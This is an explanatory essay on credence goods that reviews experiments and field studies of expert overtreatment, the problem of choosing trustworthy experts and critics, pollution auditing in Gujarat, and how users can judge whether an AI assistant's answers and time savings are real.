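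With no safeguard, a seller earns most by giving everyone the cheap treatment and charging the higher of his two prices. Clients expect this, so they know the treatment will work only half the time and is worth 5 to them on average. They will pay 3, which leaves them 2 on average, but not 4, which would leave them 1, less than they get by staying away. The most likely price is therefore 3. A client with a minor problem then gains 7, a client with a major problem loses 3, and the seller earns 1 from each.

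With liability, the seller has to provide the expensive treatment to clients who need it, so his average cost is 4. He still bills everyone at the higher price, but clients know this and compare sellers by that price alone. Competition brings the higher price down to about 5. The seller again earns 1 on average, and the client gains 10 − 5 = 5.

With verifiability alone, the seller can still undertreat, but he has to bill for the treatment he provided. His choice then depends on his mark-up on each treatment, the difference between its price and its cost. If he charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, he earns 1 either way, so he loses nothing by being honest. Clients pay 5 on average and again gain 5. Either safeguard doubles the total gain from each sale, from 3 to 6, and because sellers compete, clients receive the whole increase.

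But the mark-ups have to match exactly. If the seller charged 4 for the cheap treatment instead of 3, he would earn more on it than on the expensive one and give it to everyone, and the client's average gain would fall from 5 to 1. If he charged 8 for the expensive treatment instead of 7, he would sell that to everyone, and she would gain only 2. Clients can only tell which prices are safe if they know what each treatment costs the seller, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer acknowledge is a very strong assumption. Equal mark-ups also remove the seller's reason to cheat but don't give him a reason to be honest, so the result also assumes that a seller who earns the same either way will do the right thing.

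With both safeguards, prices matter less because the only remaining danger is overtreatment. The seller has no reason to overtreat as long as he earns at least as much on the cheap treatment as on the expensive one. Prices of 4 and 6 would meet this condition. Dulleck and Kerschbamer see something similar in taxi fares. A fixed charge for each ride makes short trips relatively profitable, which gives the driver a reason to finish one and find the next passenger.

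### The laboratory test

Dulleck and colleagues had 936 students play this game for money. Groups of four sellers and four clients traded for 16 rounds. In some versions a client faced a single seller in each round, and in others she could choose among all four. The researchers also varied whether clients had liability, verifiability, both or neither, and whether they could recognise a seller they had met before. Being able to recognise sellers made little difference to how well the market worked.

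| | No safeguard | Liability | Verifiability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One seller per client** | | | | |
| Clients who bought | 45% | 82% | 50% | 82% |
| Share of possible gains achieved | 18% | 84% | 16% | 81% |
| Client's average earnings | 1.00 | 2.12 | 1.06 | 2.37 |
| **Competing sellers** | | | | |
| Clients who bought | 73% | 99% | 88% | 98% |
| Share of possible gains achieved | 13% | 92% | 34% | 88% |
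| Client's average earnings | 1.21 | 4.56 | 2.18 | 4.51 |
| Earnings that theory predicts | 2 | about 5 | about 5 | about 5 |

The possible gains in the table are gains above what people would have earned by staying out of the market. Liability worked almost as well as the theory predicts. Verifiability had no effect when clients faced one seller and only a small effect when sellers competed, although the theory predicts that it should work as well as liability. With a single seller and no liability, clients earned less than the 1.6 they would have earned by never buying.

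Competition lowered prices by about two points, which drew in more clients, but it did not make sellers more honest. When sellers competed without safeguards, they undertreated 73 per cent of the clients who needed the expensive treatment, and more clients ended up with a treatment that did not work.

Sellers without safeguards were still more honest than the theory assumes. With one seller per client, 45 per cent of clients bought, although the theory predicted no trade because a seller who charged 3 would earn only 1 from his one client and do better by staying out. Sellers undertreated 53 per cent of the buyers with major problems, whereas the theory predicted that they would undertreat all of them. About a quarter of the sellers provided the right treatment in every round. Clients learned from bad experiences, as 57 per cent bought again in the round after a treatment that worked, compared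 with 32 per cent after undertreatment.

Verifiability failed partly because only about 4 per cent of sellers' offers had the equal mark-ups that would have kept them honest. Sellers most often chose prices of 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. These prices look fair because a seller who treats everyone correctly splits the gain evenly with each client, 4 points each for a minor problem and 2 each for a major one. But he earns twice as much on the cheap treatment, so he is tempted to give it to everyone.

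Equal mark-ups did not reliably prevent overtreatment even when sellers used them. At the most common such prices, 4 and 8, sellers earned 2 from either treatment, yet they gave the expensive one to 38 per cent of clients who needed only the cheap one. The reason may be that some sellers dislike earning less than their clients. Honest treatment of a minor problem leaves the client with 6 and the seller with 2, while overtreatment leaves them with 2 each. This evidence is thin, since 4 per cent of the offers under verifiability is only about thirty offers.

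*Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes later work that supports this explanation. Sellers in that work differed widely in how much they cared about their clients' earnings, and in whether they wanted to raise or reduce them. When mark-ups are equal, a spiteful or envious seller can harm a client without losing any profit. Liability performs about the same whatever the seller's motives, because it prevents undertreatment directly.

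However, liability in the laboratory was perfect, because the rules did not let a seller undertreat. No client had to prove that her treatment had failed or go to court. Prices may also have been unrealistically low. When liable sellers competed, they earned about 1.2 on average, less than they would have earned by staying out, so in a real market some would probably leave and the price would rise.

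Students may not behave like tradesmen either. In a laboratory experiment that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer summarise, professional car mechanics were more likely than other participants to supply unnecessary services, perhaps because they had learned to do so in their training.

### Undercover customers

Researchers can only tell whether real sellers cheat if they know the right treatment, so they usually send in a healthy customer or a machine with a fault they have planted. This gives clear results but makes undertreatment hard to catch, since a dentist, for example, cannot undertreat a patient with healthy teeth.

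In a study by Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel, described by Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, one patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 dentists in Switzerland. Fifty of them (28 per cent) recommended treatment, and the rate was higher when the patient appeared to be of low social and economic status. The researchers counted every recommendation as overtreatment, so the 28 per cent may include dentists who were overcautious or misread the X-ray as well as dishonest ones. A patient who followed the advice would have had needless treatment in any of these cases.

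Sellers also do more, or bill for more, when someone else is paying. In a 2016 experiment in Austria, undercover customers took computers to repair shops, and some told the shop that their insurance would cover the bill. The average price was about 70 euros without insurance and over 80 per cent higher with it. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that most of the increase came from unnecessary parts and charges for hours nobody had worked. Taxi drivers in Athens similarly overcharged 37 per cent of passengers who mentioned that their employer would refund the fare, compared with 20 per cent of the others.

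Another study of Athens taxis suggests that clients who know more are harder to cheat. Over 348 rides, passengers who said they did not know the city got detours about twice as long as those who seemed to be locals. Passengers who spoke English, and so seemed unlikely to understand the fares, had a 22 per cent chance of being overcharged, compared with 6 per cent for Greek speakers. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study of surgery with a similar result. The average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family, though doctors may also differ from their patients in health and willingness to have surgery.

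Many clients try to make up for knowing less than the expert by looking up their problem beforehand. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, tested whether this helps. They bought twelve identical refurbished laptops and pushed the memory modules slightly out of their slots, so each machine showed a black screen and beeped. Websites that interpret the beeps listed two possible causes, the memory or the main board. A repairer who opened the case would see the loose modules at once and could push them back in.

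The researchers sent the laptops to 119 shops in German cities between November 2015 and July 2016. Each shop first received one of five emails. Some customers only described the symptoms. Others added that they had read online that the fault might be in the memory, which was correct, or in the main board, which was wrong. The rest mentioned no cause but told the shop to go ahead if the repair cost less than a set limit, either 50 euros, roughly the price of a memory repair, or 200 euros, roughly the price of a main-board repair.

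| What the customer told the shop | Average price |
|---|---|
| Symptoms only | €38 |
| Correct guess (memory) | €45 |
| Wrong guess (main board) | €67 |
| Limit of €50 | €47 |
| Limit of €200 | €87 |

The figure for the wrong guess leaves out one bill of 450 euros, which would raise the average to almost 85 euros. The wrong guess and the high limit both raised the price substantially, while the correct guess and the low limit made no statistically significant difference. Shops claimed unrelated extra work in 22 per cent of the cases with a wrong guess or a high limit, and in 7 per cent of the others. About a third of the shops that received the low limit exceeded it, charging more than 50 euros.

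A customer who looks up her problem does not know whether her guess is right. If the two causes seem equally likely and she names one, she would pay about 56 euros on average, 18 more than if she described only the symptoms. A wrong guess could also have slowed honest repairers down, but when the researchers later surveyed 30 shops, 26 said it would probably or certainly not lengthen the job. Kerschbamer and colleagues conclude that a client with a simple problem should keep her guess to herself. A guess might help more when the fault is hard to find, but they did not test this.

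These results are compatible with the taxi results. A passenger who knows the shortest route will notice a detour, so the driver has little reason to try one. But a customer who blames the wrong part shows the repairer that she would probably believe a bill for that part.

Kerschbamer and colleagues found that online ratings were more useful. In 2017 they took laptops with the same fault to 58 shops in Berlin. Shops rated above the median charged 43 euros on average, and those rated below it charged 60. Customers cannot judge whether a repair was necessary, and their reviews mostly described whether the staff were friendly and the machine worked. Yet shops that did well on these points also tended to charge less. But among reviews that the rating site Yelp had marked as less reliable, more praise went with higher prices.

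### What a client can ask for

The most direct remedy is to ask one expert what is wrong and pay another to fix it, as patients do when a doctor prescribes a drug and a pharmacist sells it. In the United States, orders for MRI scans rose sharply after doctors who were not radiologists bought their own scanners and could bill for the scans.

Separating diagnosis from sale reduced overtreatment by 26 per cent in a 2017 laboratory experiment that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer summarise, but it increased undertreatment by 19 per cent, and the overall gain was not statistically significant. Separation can also be expensive. A mechanic who has opened a gearbox to find a fault can repair it then and there, while a separate inspector would have to reassemble it for someone else to take apart again. The client should also ask how the adviser is paid, since one who takes a commission has much the same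 incentive as a seller. In a study of life insurance agents in India, as few as 5 per cent of recommendations suited the customer, and the agents tended to recommend policies that paid them more.

A client can get a second opinion and, if the two experts agree, still have the convenience of buying the diagnosis and the treatment from one seller. In the Swiss dental study, a dentist chosen at random had a 28 per cent chance of recommending treatment to a healthy patient. If dentists' mistakes were independent, two dentists would both have recommended treatment only about 8 per cent of the time. But an ambiguous X-ray could mislead both, so their mistakes may not be independent.

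Whether a second opinion is worth its price depends on how often the first is wrong. Suppose the expensive treatment costs 4 more than the cheap one, half of all clients need it, and sellers also recommend it to a quarter of those who don't. Out of 80 clients, sellers recommend it to the 40 who need it and to 10 who don't, so one such recommendation in five is wrong. An honest second opinion then saves the client a fifth of 4, or 0.8, on average, and if it costs more than that, she should accept the first recommendation. If sellers recommended the expensive treatment to everyone, half the recommendations would be wrong and an honest second opinion would be worth 2, but she might not find an honest expert to give it.

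Clients do not seem to benefit from telling an expert that they have consulted another. When the Swiss patient told some dentists that he had sent his X-ray to an online service and was waiting for its opinion, overtreatment did not fall significantly. Kerschbamer and colleagues report a similar result for German computer repairs, where telling a shop that another expert had already seen the machine neither lowered the price nor made a successful repair more likely. They suggest that a repairer may expect a customer on her second visit to accept whatever he says, because a third visit would take more time and money. The reason to get a second opinion is therefore to compare it with the first.

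She can also ask for a guarantee that the problem will be gone, which is the closest she can come to the liability that worked so well in the laboratory. The guarantee works best with a single price that the seller sets before diagnosing the problem. He then has to do enough work to solve it, and he earns nothing extra by doing more or by claiming that he did.

Sellers have good reasons to avoid such offers. In the worked example, a fixed price of 5 earns the seller 3 when the problem is minor but loses him 1 when it is major, so he would like to turn away clients with major problems. A rival could also offer only the cheap treatment, for 3. A client who tried the rival first would pay 3 half the time and the fixed price of 5 otherwise, an average of 4. She would save money on average if a second diagnosis cost less than 2. But the seller with the fixed price would then see only clients with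 major problems, and he would have to raise his price to 7 to earn his usual margin of 1. Clients would pay 3 or 7, which again averages 5, and half of them would also pay for a second diagnosis. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention a possible example of this split, between backyard garages that do small repairs and main dealers that do everything.

Guarantees are also hard to enforce. A poor repair may last for months, and when the car breaks down again, the cause may be the owner's neglect or something else. An owner with a very generous guarantee has less reason to look after the car. In medicine, good treatment often fails, and a patient can't easily prove to a court that she is still in pain. Where the diagnosis is uncertain, liability may encourage overtreatment, because the seller can protect himself by doing more than is probably needed.

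Finally, the client can ask for proof of the work. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* opens with the common advice to have the mechanic put the replaced part in the boot. This works only if the client can tell that the part came from her car and is the one on her bill, and many drivers could not tell an oil filter from an air filter. The old part also does not prove that it needed replacing, unless she can see what was wrong with it. Labour cannot be checked this way, but some trades publish standard times for common repairs, which she can compare with the hours on her bill.

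Dulleck and colleagues concluded from their laboratory experiment that making sellers prove what they had done was practically no help by itself. It also added little when sellers were already liable. Clients with both safeguards earned a little more than those with liability alone when they faced one seller, and about the same when sellers competed. The sellers' two prices were usually close together, so a false bill cost the client only a point or two. Proof is worth more when the prices are far apart, as they are for a gasket and a radiator.

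## Choosing which expert or critic to rely on

A client who wants a second opinion has to choose whom to ask, but choosing the right expert seems to take the knowledge she hopes to get from him. If she knew enough about gearboxes to tell good mechanics from bad ones, she might not need to ask a mechanic. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces this novice's problem to Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a man who only pretends to be one. Critics do not remove the problem, because a buyer who cannot judge a product often cannot judge its reviewers either.

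### A king, a farmer and smallpox

In *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*, Wentworth uses the death of Louis XV of France to show how hard it is to choose an expert when you can't judge their claims. The king was one of the richest and most powerful people in the world when he died of smallpox in 1774. That same year an English dairy farmer, Benjamin Jesty, protected his wife and children by deliberately infecting them with cowpox, a mild disease that makes people immune to smallpox. The king could have paid almost any price for such protection, but thousands of healers claimed to offer it, and Wentworth argues that the king had no way to tell the real remedy from the rest.

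The example is weaker than it first appears, because doctors already had another treatment that worked. They could inoculate healthy people with a small dose of smallpox, which usually made them only mildly ill and left them immune, although some died. The Paris medical faculty argued bitterly over the practice and in 1768 decided more or less to tolerate it (Hektoen International, 2021). Catherine the Great of Russia set an example by being inoculated that October. Louis XVI and his brother were inoculated only after Louis XV had died.

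Other rulers had found a way to judge inoculation without understanding smallpox. According to *Fire with fire*, a history of inoculation, European princes and nobles often sponsored trials on children in charitable institutions before they accepted the procedure. They could count how many of the children survived, though the children bore the risk.

Wentworth's point is partly right. Cowpox was safer than inoculation, but Jesty had treated only three people, so a king who heard about them would have had good reason to doubt him.

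A rich buyer can also offer a prize for results, or ask rival experts to bet against each other. This works if she can recognise success. Someone who doesn't know how to cut a key can still check that it opens a lock. But a homeowner who offers a prize for a lock that nobody can pick may get it and still be burgled through a window, because she also needed an expert to tell her what to ask for.

### Judging experts by their arguments

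Goldman compares the novice with a juror who hears two witnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime, but she may be able to find out whether each witness was there and how good his eyesight is. Goldman discusses five sources of similar evidence about experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their competence, their interests, and their track records. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that none of these can help a novice who is genuinely at a loss about whom to trust.

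A novice can rarely judge an expert's argument on its merits. If one mechanic blames low compression in a cylinder and another says the reading is normal for the engine's age, the car's owner cannot tell who is right. Goldman calls such statements esoteric, because only people with the relevant expertise can check them. But the owner may still learn something from how the mechanics argue. If the first answers every objection the second raises, and the second never answers the first, Goldman thinks the owner has some reason to believe the first knows more.

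Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. Levy expects a well-prepared debater to outshine an expert every time, unless the expert is also good at debating. Willingness to correct popular mistakes is no more reliable a sign of expertise, since people who sell quack remedies often begin by explaining what ordinary doctors get wrong. A real expert may also leave an objection unanswered because they think it is silly. Listening to arguments is therefore most useful for ruling out people who cannot answer simple questions about their own work.

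### Agreement and credentials

The number of experts on each side is easy to count but means little unless they reached their views separately. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but a novice who has heard the guru learns nothing more from hearing the followers.

Suppose a car owner thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that her gearbox needs replacing, and that a mechanic who examines it is right 80 per cent of the time. If one mechanic tells her to replace it, her confidence that it needs replacing should rise to 80 per cent. If a second mechanic examines the car separately and agrees, it should rise to 94 per cent. But if he only repeats what the first one said, it should stay at 80 per cent, even if ten more people repeat it. If two other mechanics then examine the car separately and both say the gearbox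 is fine, her confidence should fall to 20 per cent, even though the first mechanic and the people repeating him outnumber them.

Goldman shows that a follower's agreement with a guru adds no evidence if the follower is just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right. This can be true even if the follower sometimes disagrees. His agreement counts only if he had some chance of catching the guru's mistake, for example by examining the car himself or by listening to the guru's reasons and looking for faults in them.

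The car owner can get an independent second opinion by not telling the second mechanic what the first one said. An outsider has a much harder time judging whether thousands of scientists are independent enough. Levy points out that scientists have to rely on one another. A biologist accepts evolutionary theory partly on trust, for example, and co-authors often cannot repeat each other's work. The healthy amount of reliance varies by field, and Levy thinks only someone with expertise in the field can know what it is. People who reject climate science exploit this difficulty by dismissing the consensus as groupthink. They can also find plenty of apparent experts who agree with them.

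Degrees, licences and prizes are appraisals by other experts. A novice can check that a certificate is genuine and find out who issued it. But Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because certifiers pass trainees who have learned the methods and facts the certifiers consider fundamental. A school of astrology could award degrees on the same basis, so a genuine degree does not show that what its holder learned is correct.

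An interest group can set up its own institutions and prizes, or recruit people with excellent credentials. Levy gives the example of Frederick Seitz, once president of the US National Academy of Sciences, who allied himself with people working to spread doubt about established science. A ranking of experts by other experts has a similar weakness, since the novice then has to decide whether to trust whoever compiled it.

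### Interests

An expert's interests are often easier to discover than his competence. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38 per cent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies.

Suppose both groups studied equally good drugs and the nonprofit studies were always right. Out of every 100 drugs, 38 would deserve an unfavourable verdict, but the company-sponsored studies would give one to only 5. At least 33 of their other 95 verdicts, about a third, would then be wrong. The real share may be lower, because companies may have sponsored studies mainly of their most promising drugs.

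A sponsor can also mislead people without paying anyone to lie. The tobacco industry funded research that drew attention to real but very rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking. Levy notes that it takes expertise to see why this funding was corrupting while a grant from a public health agency is not.

Biases that affect a whole field are harder for a novice to notice than one expert's commission. Goldman suggests that researchers competing for funds may all exaggerate the strength of their evidence, especially to outsiders. Levy adds that many scientists depend on grants for their salaries, so climate sceptics can accuse climate scientists of having financial motives too. He thinks a novice would find it hard to show that the pressures on the two sides are unequal, though he does not claim that they are equal. When only one of two experts gains from the answer, however, Goldman's advice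 to prefer the other still seems sound.

### Track records

Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best source of evidence. A novice who cannot judge an expert's answers today might seem equally unable to judge last year's, but Goldman replies that a statement can be esoteric at one time and easy to check at another. His example is a prediction that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether this was true, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to see whether it is.

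Predicting an eclipse takes expertise, but a novice can check whether the prediction was right. If a forecaster keeps getting eclipses right, she can conclude that he knows something she does not, without learning any astronomy.

The same reasoning lets people verify abilities they lack. Suppose a colour-blind woman has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to her, and a friend says he can tell them apart. She holds them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them to him again and asks whether she did. If he were guessing, he would have one chance in 1,024 of being right ten times in a row. After ten correct answers, she can be almost sure that he sees a difference, although she cannot see it herself.

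Luck is an even less likely explanation when a question has many possible answers, as in Goldman's example of a doctor choosing among tens of thousands of medicines. A novice can also use some experts' track records to judge people who do not have one yet. If she has confirmed that a few experts know their field, she has some reason to trust the people they have trained or recommended. Credentials can therefore rest on a confirmed track record, which a diploma in astrology does not.

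An expert can fake a track record by publicising only his successes, so a novice needs to see every forecast he made, with proof that he made it before the outcome was known. Luck can also produce a good record. If a thousand people each guess the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, about one will get all ten right, and a novice who hears only from him will think he is skilled. A repairer can also improve his record by turning away difficult jobs.

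Even an honest record covers only the outcomes people can observe, so a garage's record can show undertreatment but not overtreatment. Levy points out that a driver cannot tell whether her mechanic replaces too many brake pads by comparing his advice with other mechanics' advice, because their customers may drive differently. A fair comparison would need a large sample of drivers, randomly assigned to mechanics.

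In other cases, the experts disagree about what happened. Lockdowns probably prevented many COVID-19 deaths, but they probably also did economic and psychological harm. Economists and epidemiologists who disagree about whether the benefits outweighed the harms will also disagree about whose advice was better, and a novice cannot settle this by looking at the record.

### Whether novices should stop trying

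Levy concludes that philosophers should give up on the novice's problem. He compares a novice who applies Goldman's tests to an expert who judges questions outside his own field, which philosophers call epistemic trespassing. A virologist is a trained scientist, but he is not a reliable guide when he decides for himself whether the benefits of a lockdown outweigh its costs. A novice has even less training when he tries to decide whether a field's experts are independent enough, or whether their funding has biased them.

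Levy accepts that people use these tests, but he thinks they use them to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts a university will trust its graduates, and someone who trusts a news channel will trust the experts it invites. He argues that viewers of Fox News and readers of the *New York Times* both respond rationally to the signs of expertise they are given. If one group ends up with worse beliefs about the climate, this is because it started with worse sources, and checking credentials more carefully would not help.

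Levy would prefer to change those signs so that reliable sources are easier to recognise. He compares this to the history of trade. As societies grew larger and more anonymous, buyers could no longer rely on knowing a seller personally, so governments, trade associations and stock exchanges developed other ways of assuring quality and credit. He wants similar institutions for information, which might give more reliable news sources a wider reach. He admits this would be hard to do without giving governments or companies too much power.

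Levy's argument is strongest for long-running public disputes in which both sides have credentials, funding and good speakers. He suggests that if a clear track record could settle such a dispute, it would already have done so. This reasoning does not apply to a driver who has moved to a new town and has not yet compared the local garages. Levy accepts that a record of successful repairs can help someone choose between two mechanics. His remedy also requires someone to decide which sources deserve a wider reach, and that person will face the novice's problem in every field but their own.

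A novice who has chosen an expert still has to decide how closely to follow him. Some philosophers think the expert's word should replace her own reasons entirely, because she will make more mistakes if she sometimes overrules him. They compare this to predicting the colour of a light that flashes green 75 per cent of the time and red otherwise. Someone who always predicts green will be right 75 per cent of the time, but someone who predicts green only 75 per cent of the time, hoping to catch some of the reds, will be right 62.5 per cent of the time.

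In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey objects that a novice who follows this rule cannot reject even an outrageous statement, because she has set aside everything she knows that counts against it. Lackey prefers to think of experts as advisers. This seems safer for a novice who may have chosen the wrong expert, as long as she overrules the expert only on matters she knows about. For example, a patient who knows she is allergic to penicillin should refuse it even from a doctor with an excellent record.

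### Star ratings and laboratory tests

Other customers are the critics whom shoppers can consult most easily. To test how much customers' star ratings reveal about quality, De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein (2016), in *Navigating by the stars*, compared average Amazon ratings with *Consumer Reports* laboratory scores for 1,272 products in 120 categories, including car seats, bike helmets and smoke alarms. When two products had different user ratings, the higher-rated one did better in the tests only 57 per cent of the time, according to CU Boulder's *Consumers' trust in online user ratings misplaced, says CU-Boulder study* (2016). Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. User ratings also did not predict resale prices.

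Many products have too few reviews for their average rating to mean much, but the researchers found that shoppers trust these averages about as much as averages from many reviews. Suppose individual ratings typically differ from a product's average by about 1.2 stars. If two equally good products have 25 reviews each, their averages will often differ by 0.3 stars by chance alone, so a shopper should ignore a gap of 0.2. With 2,500 reviews each, a gap of 0.2 would almost certainly reflect a real difference in what customers thought.

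More reviews would not solve every problem, because customers seldom compare products side by side under the same conditions. When two products perform equally well, customers tend to give higher ratings to the more expensive one, or to the one from a premium brand. *Consumers Believe Star Ratings are Comparable Even When They are Not* (Meister and Reinholtz, 2022) argues that people also rate a product against their expectations. Four stars for a cheap tent may mean it was good for the money, while four stars for an expedition tent may mean it leaked once in a storm. Higher expectations could lower an expensive product's rating while its prestige raises it, so a shopper cannot correct for price simply by taking off half a star.

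The study drew several objections. Winer and Fader (2016), in *Objective vs. Online Ratings*, thought the weak relationship was unsurprising given unresolved statistical issues. Another marketing researcher, Itamar Simonson, questioned whether objective performance matters, and de Langhe and colleagues replied in *Star wars* that it does. Customers may also care about things that laboratory tests leave out, such as the looks, popularity and emotional benefits mentioned in The Conversation's *How to split the good from the bad in online reviews*.

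Given these objections, a low match between customer ratings and test results does not show that customers are wrong about what they experience. A cyclist can learn from other customers whether a helmet is comfortable, but few of them have crashed in it, and none can compare how two helmets perform in the same crash. She should use customer ratings for comfort and laboratory ratings for protection, because averaging them would hide the difference between the two.

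Sellers can also buy praise. If a product's honest reviews average 4 stars, the seller needs one fake five-star review for each honest one to raise the average to 4.5. If each fake review cost 20 dollars, for example, this would cost 200 dollars for a product with ten honest reviews and 20,000 dollars for one with a thousand. New products are therefore the cheapest to promote this way, and shoppers also have the least other information about them. Review sites try to filter out suspicious reviews, which seems worth doing, given how misleading Yelp's less reliable reviews of Berlin computer repairers were.

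### Auditors in Gujarat

Professional critics can measure things that customers cannot, but many are paid by the firms they judge. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain highly polluting plants must hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that tested what would happen if the plants no longer chose or paid their auditors.

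Under the existing system, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants could still shop for a lenient auditor. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost around 40,000. Some auditors were probably submitting readings they had never taken.

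The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system. They picked each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers then made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

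For comparison, the engineers also repeated readings at plants that had stayed under the old system. There, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant met the legal standard. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, perhaps because the regulator would take less interest in a plant that seemed to have barely passed. The new system reduced false passes by 80 per cent, to about 6 per cent of readings.

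Several auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from recruiting more honest people. The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

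The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced all the changes together. They argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor who received a higher fee but faced no checks could keep the money and take a bribe as well. Checks would do less if he still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired, and choosing him at random would not help if his fee were too low to pay for the measurements. Audits under the new system also cost nearly twice the usual price. Auditors under both systems arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could still turn on its pollution controls just for the day of the visit.

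The problem also occurs outside Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues mention research by Günter Strobl and Han Xia on two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

### What to ask a critic

A buyer should first ask who pays the critic, since she can often find this out in a few minutes. She should also ask who chooses the critic, because a plant that can replace its auditor has power over him even if somebody else pays him. *Consumer Reports* buys the products it tests and takes no advertising. Readers can check for themselves that its pages carry no advertisements, but they have to trust its assurance that outside parties do not control its decisions (Consumer Reports, 2026).

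She should then ask what the critic measured. An overall score may combine things she cares about with things she does not, and a star rating may reflect little more than whether the parcel arrived on time. She should look for the quantity measured and the test conditions, such as a room's temperature three feet from an air conditioner. If a certificate costs less than the measurements it is supposed to be based on, the critic may not have made them.

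Next, she should ask whether the test could have revealed the defect she worries about. Suppose that one model in five has a dangerous fault. If the test would reveal the fault nine times out of ten, a pass reduces the chance that a model is faulty from 20 per cent to about 2. If the test would reveal it only one time in ten, a pass reduces the chance only to about 18 per cent, even if the critic is honest and competent. Thousands of good reviews for a smoke alarm are similarly weak evidence that it works in a fire if hardly any of the reviewers have had one.

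The last question is what the critic would lose by giving a wrong verdict. An anonymous reviewer loses nothing. In the second year of the Gujarat experiment, auditors in the least accurate quarter earned a third less per audit than those in the most accurate half, and they knew that engineers would repeat some of their readings. Without such checks, even a critic with a valuable reputation may have as little to fear as a seller whose customers almost never notice a defect.

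## Checking an AI system's answers as its user

An AI assistant writes a new answer each time someone asks it a question, so a user can't rely on someone else's check the way she can when a magazine tests one of thousands of identical kettles. Published test scores may help her estimate how often such answers are right, but nobody else has examined the one she has just received. How much checking it needs depends on when she would find out that it was wrong.

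### When an error shows

A user notices some errors immediately. If she asks for a program and it fails its first test, she knows about the error before she relies on the program. Other errors appear later, as when a plan for moving house looks sensible until the van arrives a day before she gets the keys. Some errors she never discovers. A patient who asks an AI assistant about a headache may be told that the cause is harmless and never learn that a doctor would have suspected something else. A student who asks for a summary of the research on a topic cannot tell that it leaves out the best study.

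These cases correspond to search, experience and credence goods, except that the user acts on the answer instead of paying for it. The same assistant can be all three, even within one task:

| Task | Shows at once | Shows later | May never show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a program | It crashes on its test | It fails on unusual input | It runs more slowly than it needs to |
| Planning a journey | The route starts in the wrong city | A connection is too tight | A better route was available |
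| Summarising research | A sentence makes no sense | A colleague spots a misquoted study | An important study is missing |
| Explaining a symptom | The answer is about a different symptom | The suggested remedy does not work | The answer missed an illness |

How easily an AI system's answer can be checked depends as much on the user as on the task. A user who asks for a translation of a letter can spot a mistake before sending it if she reads both languages. If she reads only one, she may learn of the mistake from an odd reply, or she may never get a reply and not know why.

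Programmers have unusually good ways to check an answer, but a program can pass its tests and still be poor work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, asked maintainers of software projects to judge AI-written changes. According to the technology site The Decoder, four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 contributions and would have rejected about half of those that had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers were strict, since they accepted only 68 per cent of the reference solutions METR used for comparison. METR also says that better prompting might get more AI-written code through review. Still, a user who only runs such a program would see that it works and miss what the maintainers objected to.

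A user can sometimes catch errors sooner by asking for a test along with a program and running it, or by asking for the page number along with a quotation and looking it up. Checking the page exposes an invented quotation, but it doesn't reveal a source that the assistant left out.

### Whether the tool saved any time

Speed seems like something a user could judge for herself by looking at the clock. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which METR tested this. METR recruited 16 experienced software developers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real jobs they needed to do, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each job.

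The developers completed 246 jobs, which took about two hours each on average. Economists and machine-learning experts also predicted how much AI would help.

| Source | Effect of allowing AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter |
| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter |
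| Measured | 19% longer |

A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took about 119 minutes with it, but the developers believed it had taken about 80.

The developers had a fair idea of which jobs would be long. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 for jobs with AI and 0.59 for jobs without it. They had finished many jobs, but each developer did a given job only once, with AI or without it, and could not see how long it would have taken the other way. Similarly, a motorist who has paid for a new radiator never sees whether a gasket would have been enough.

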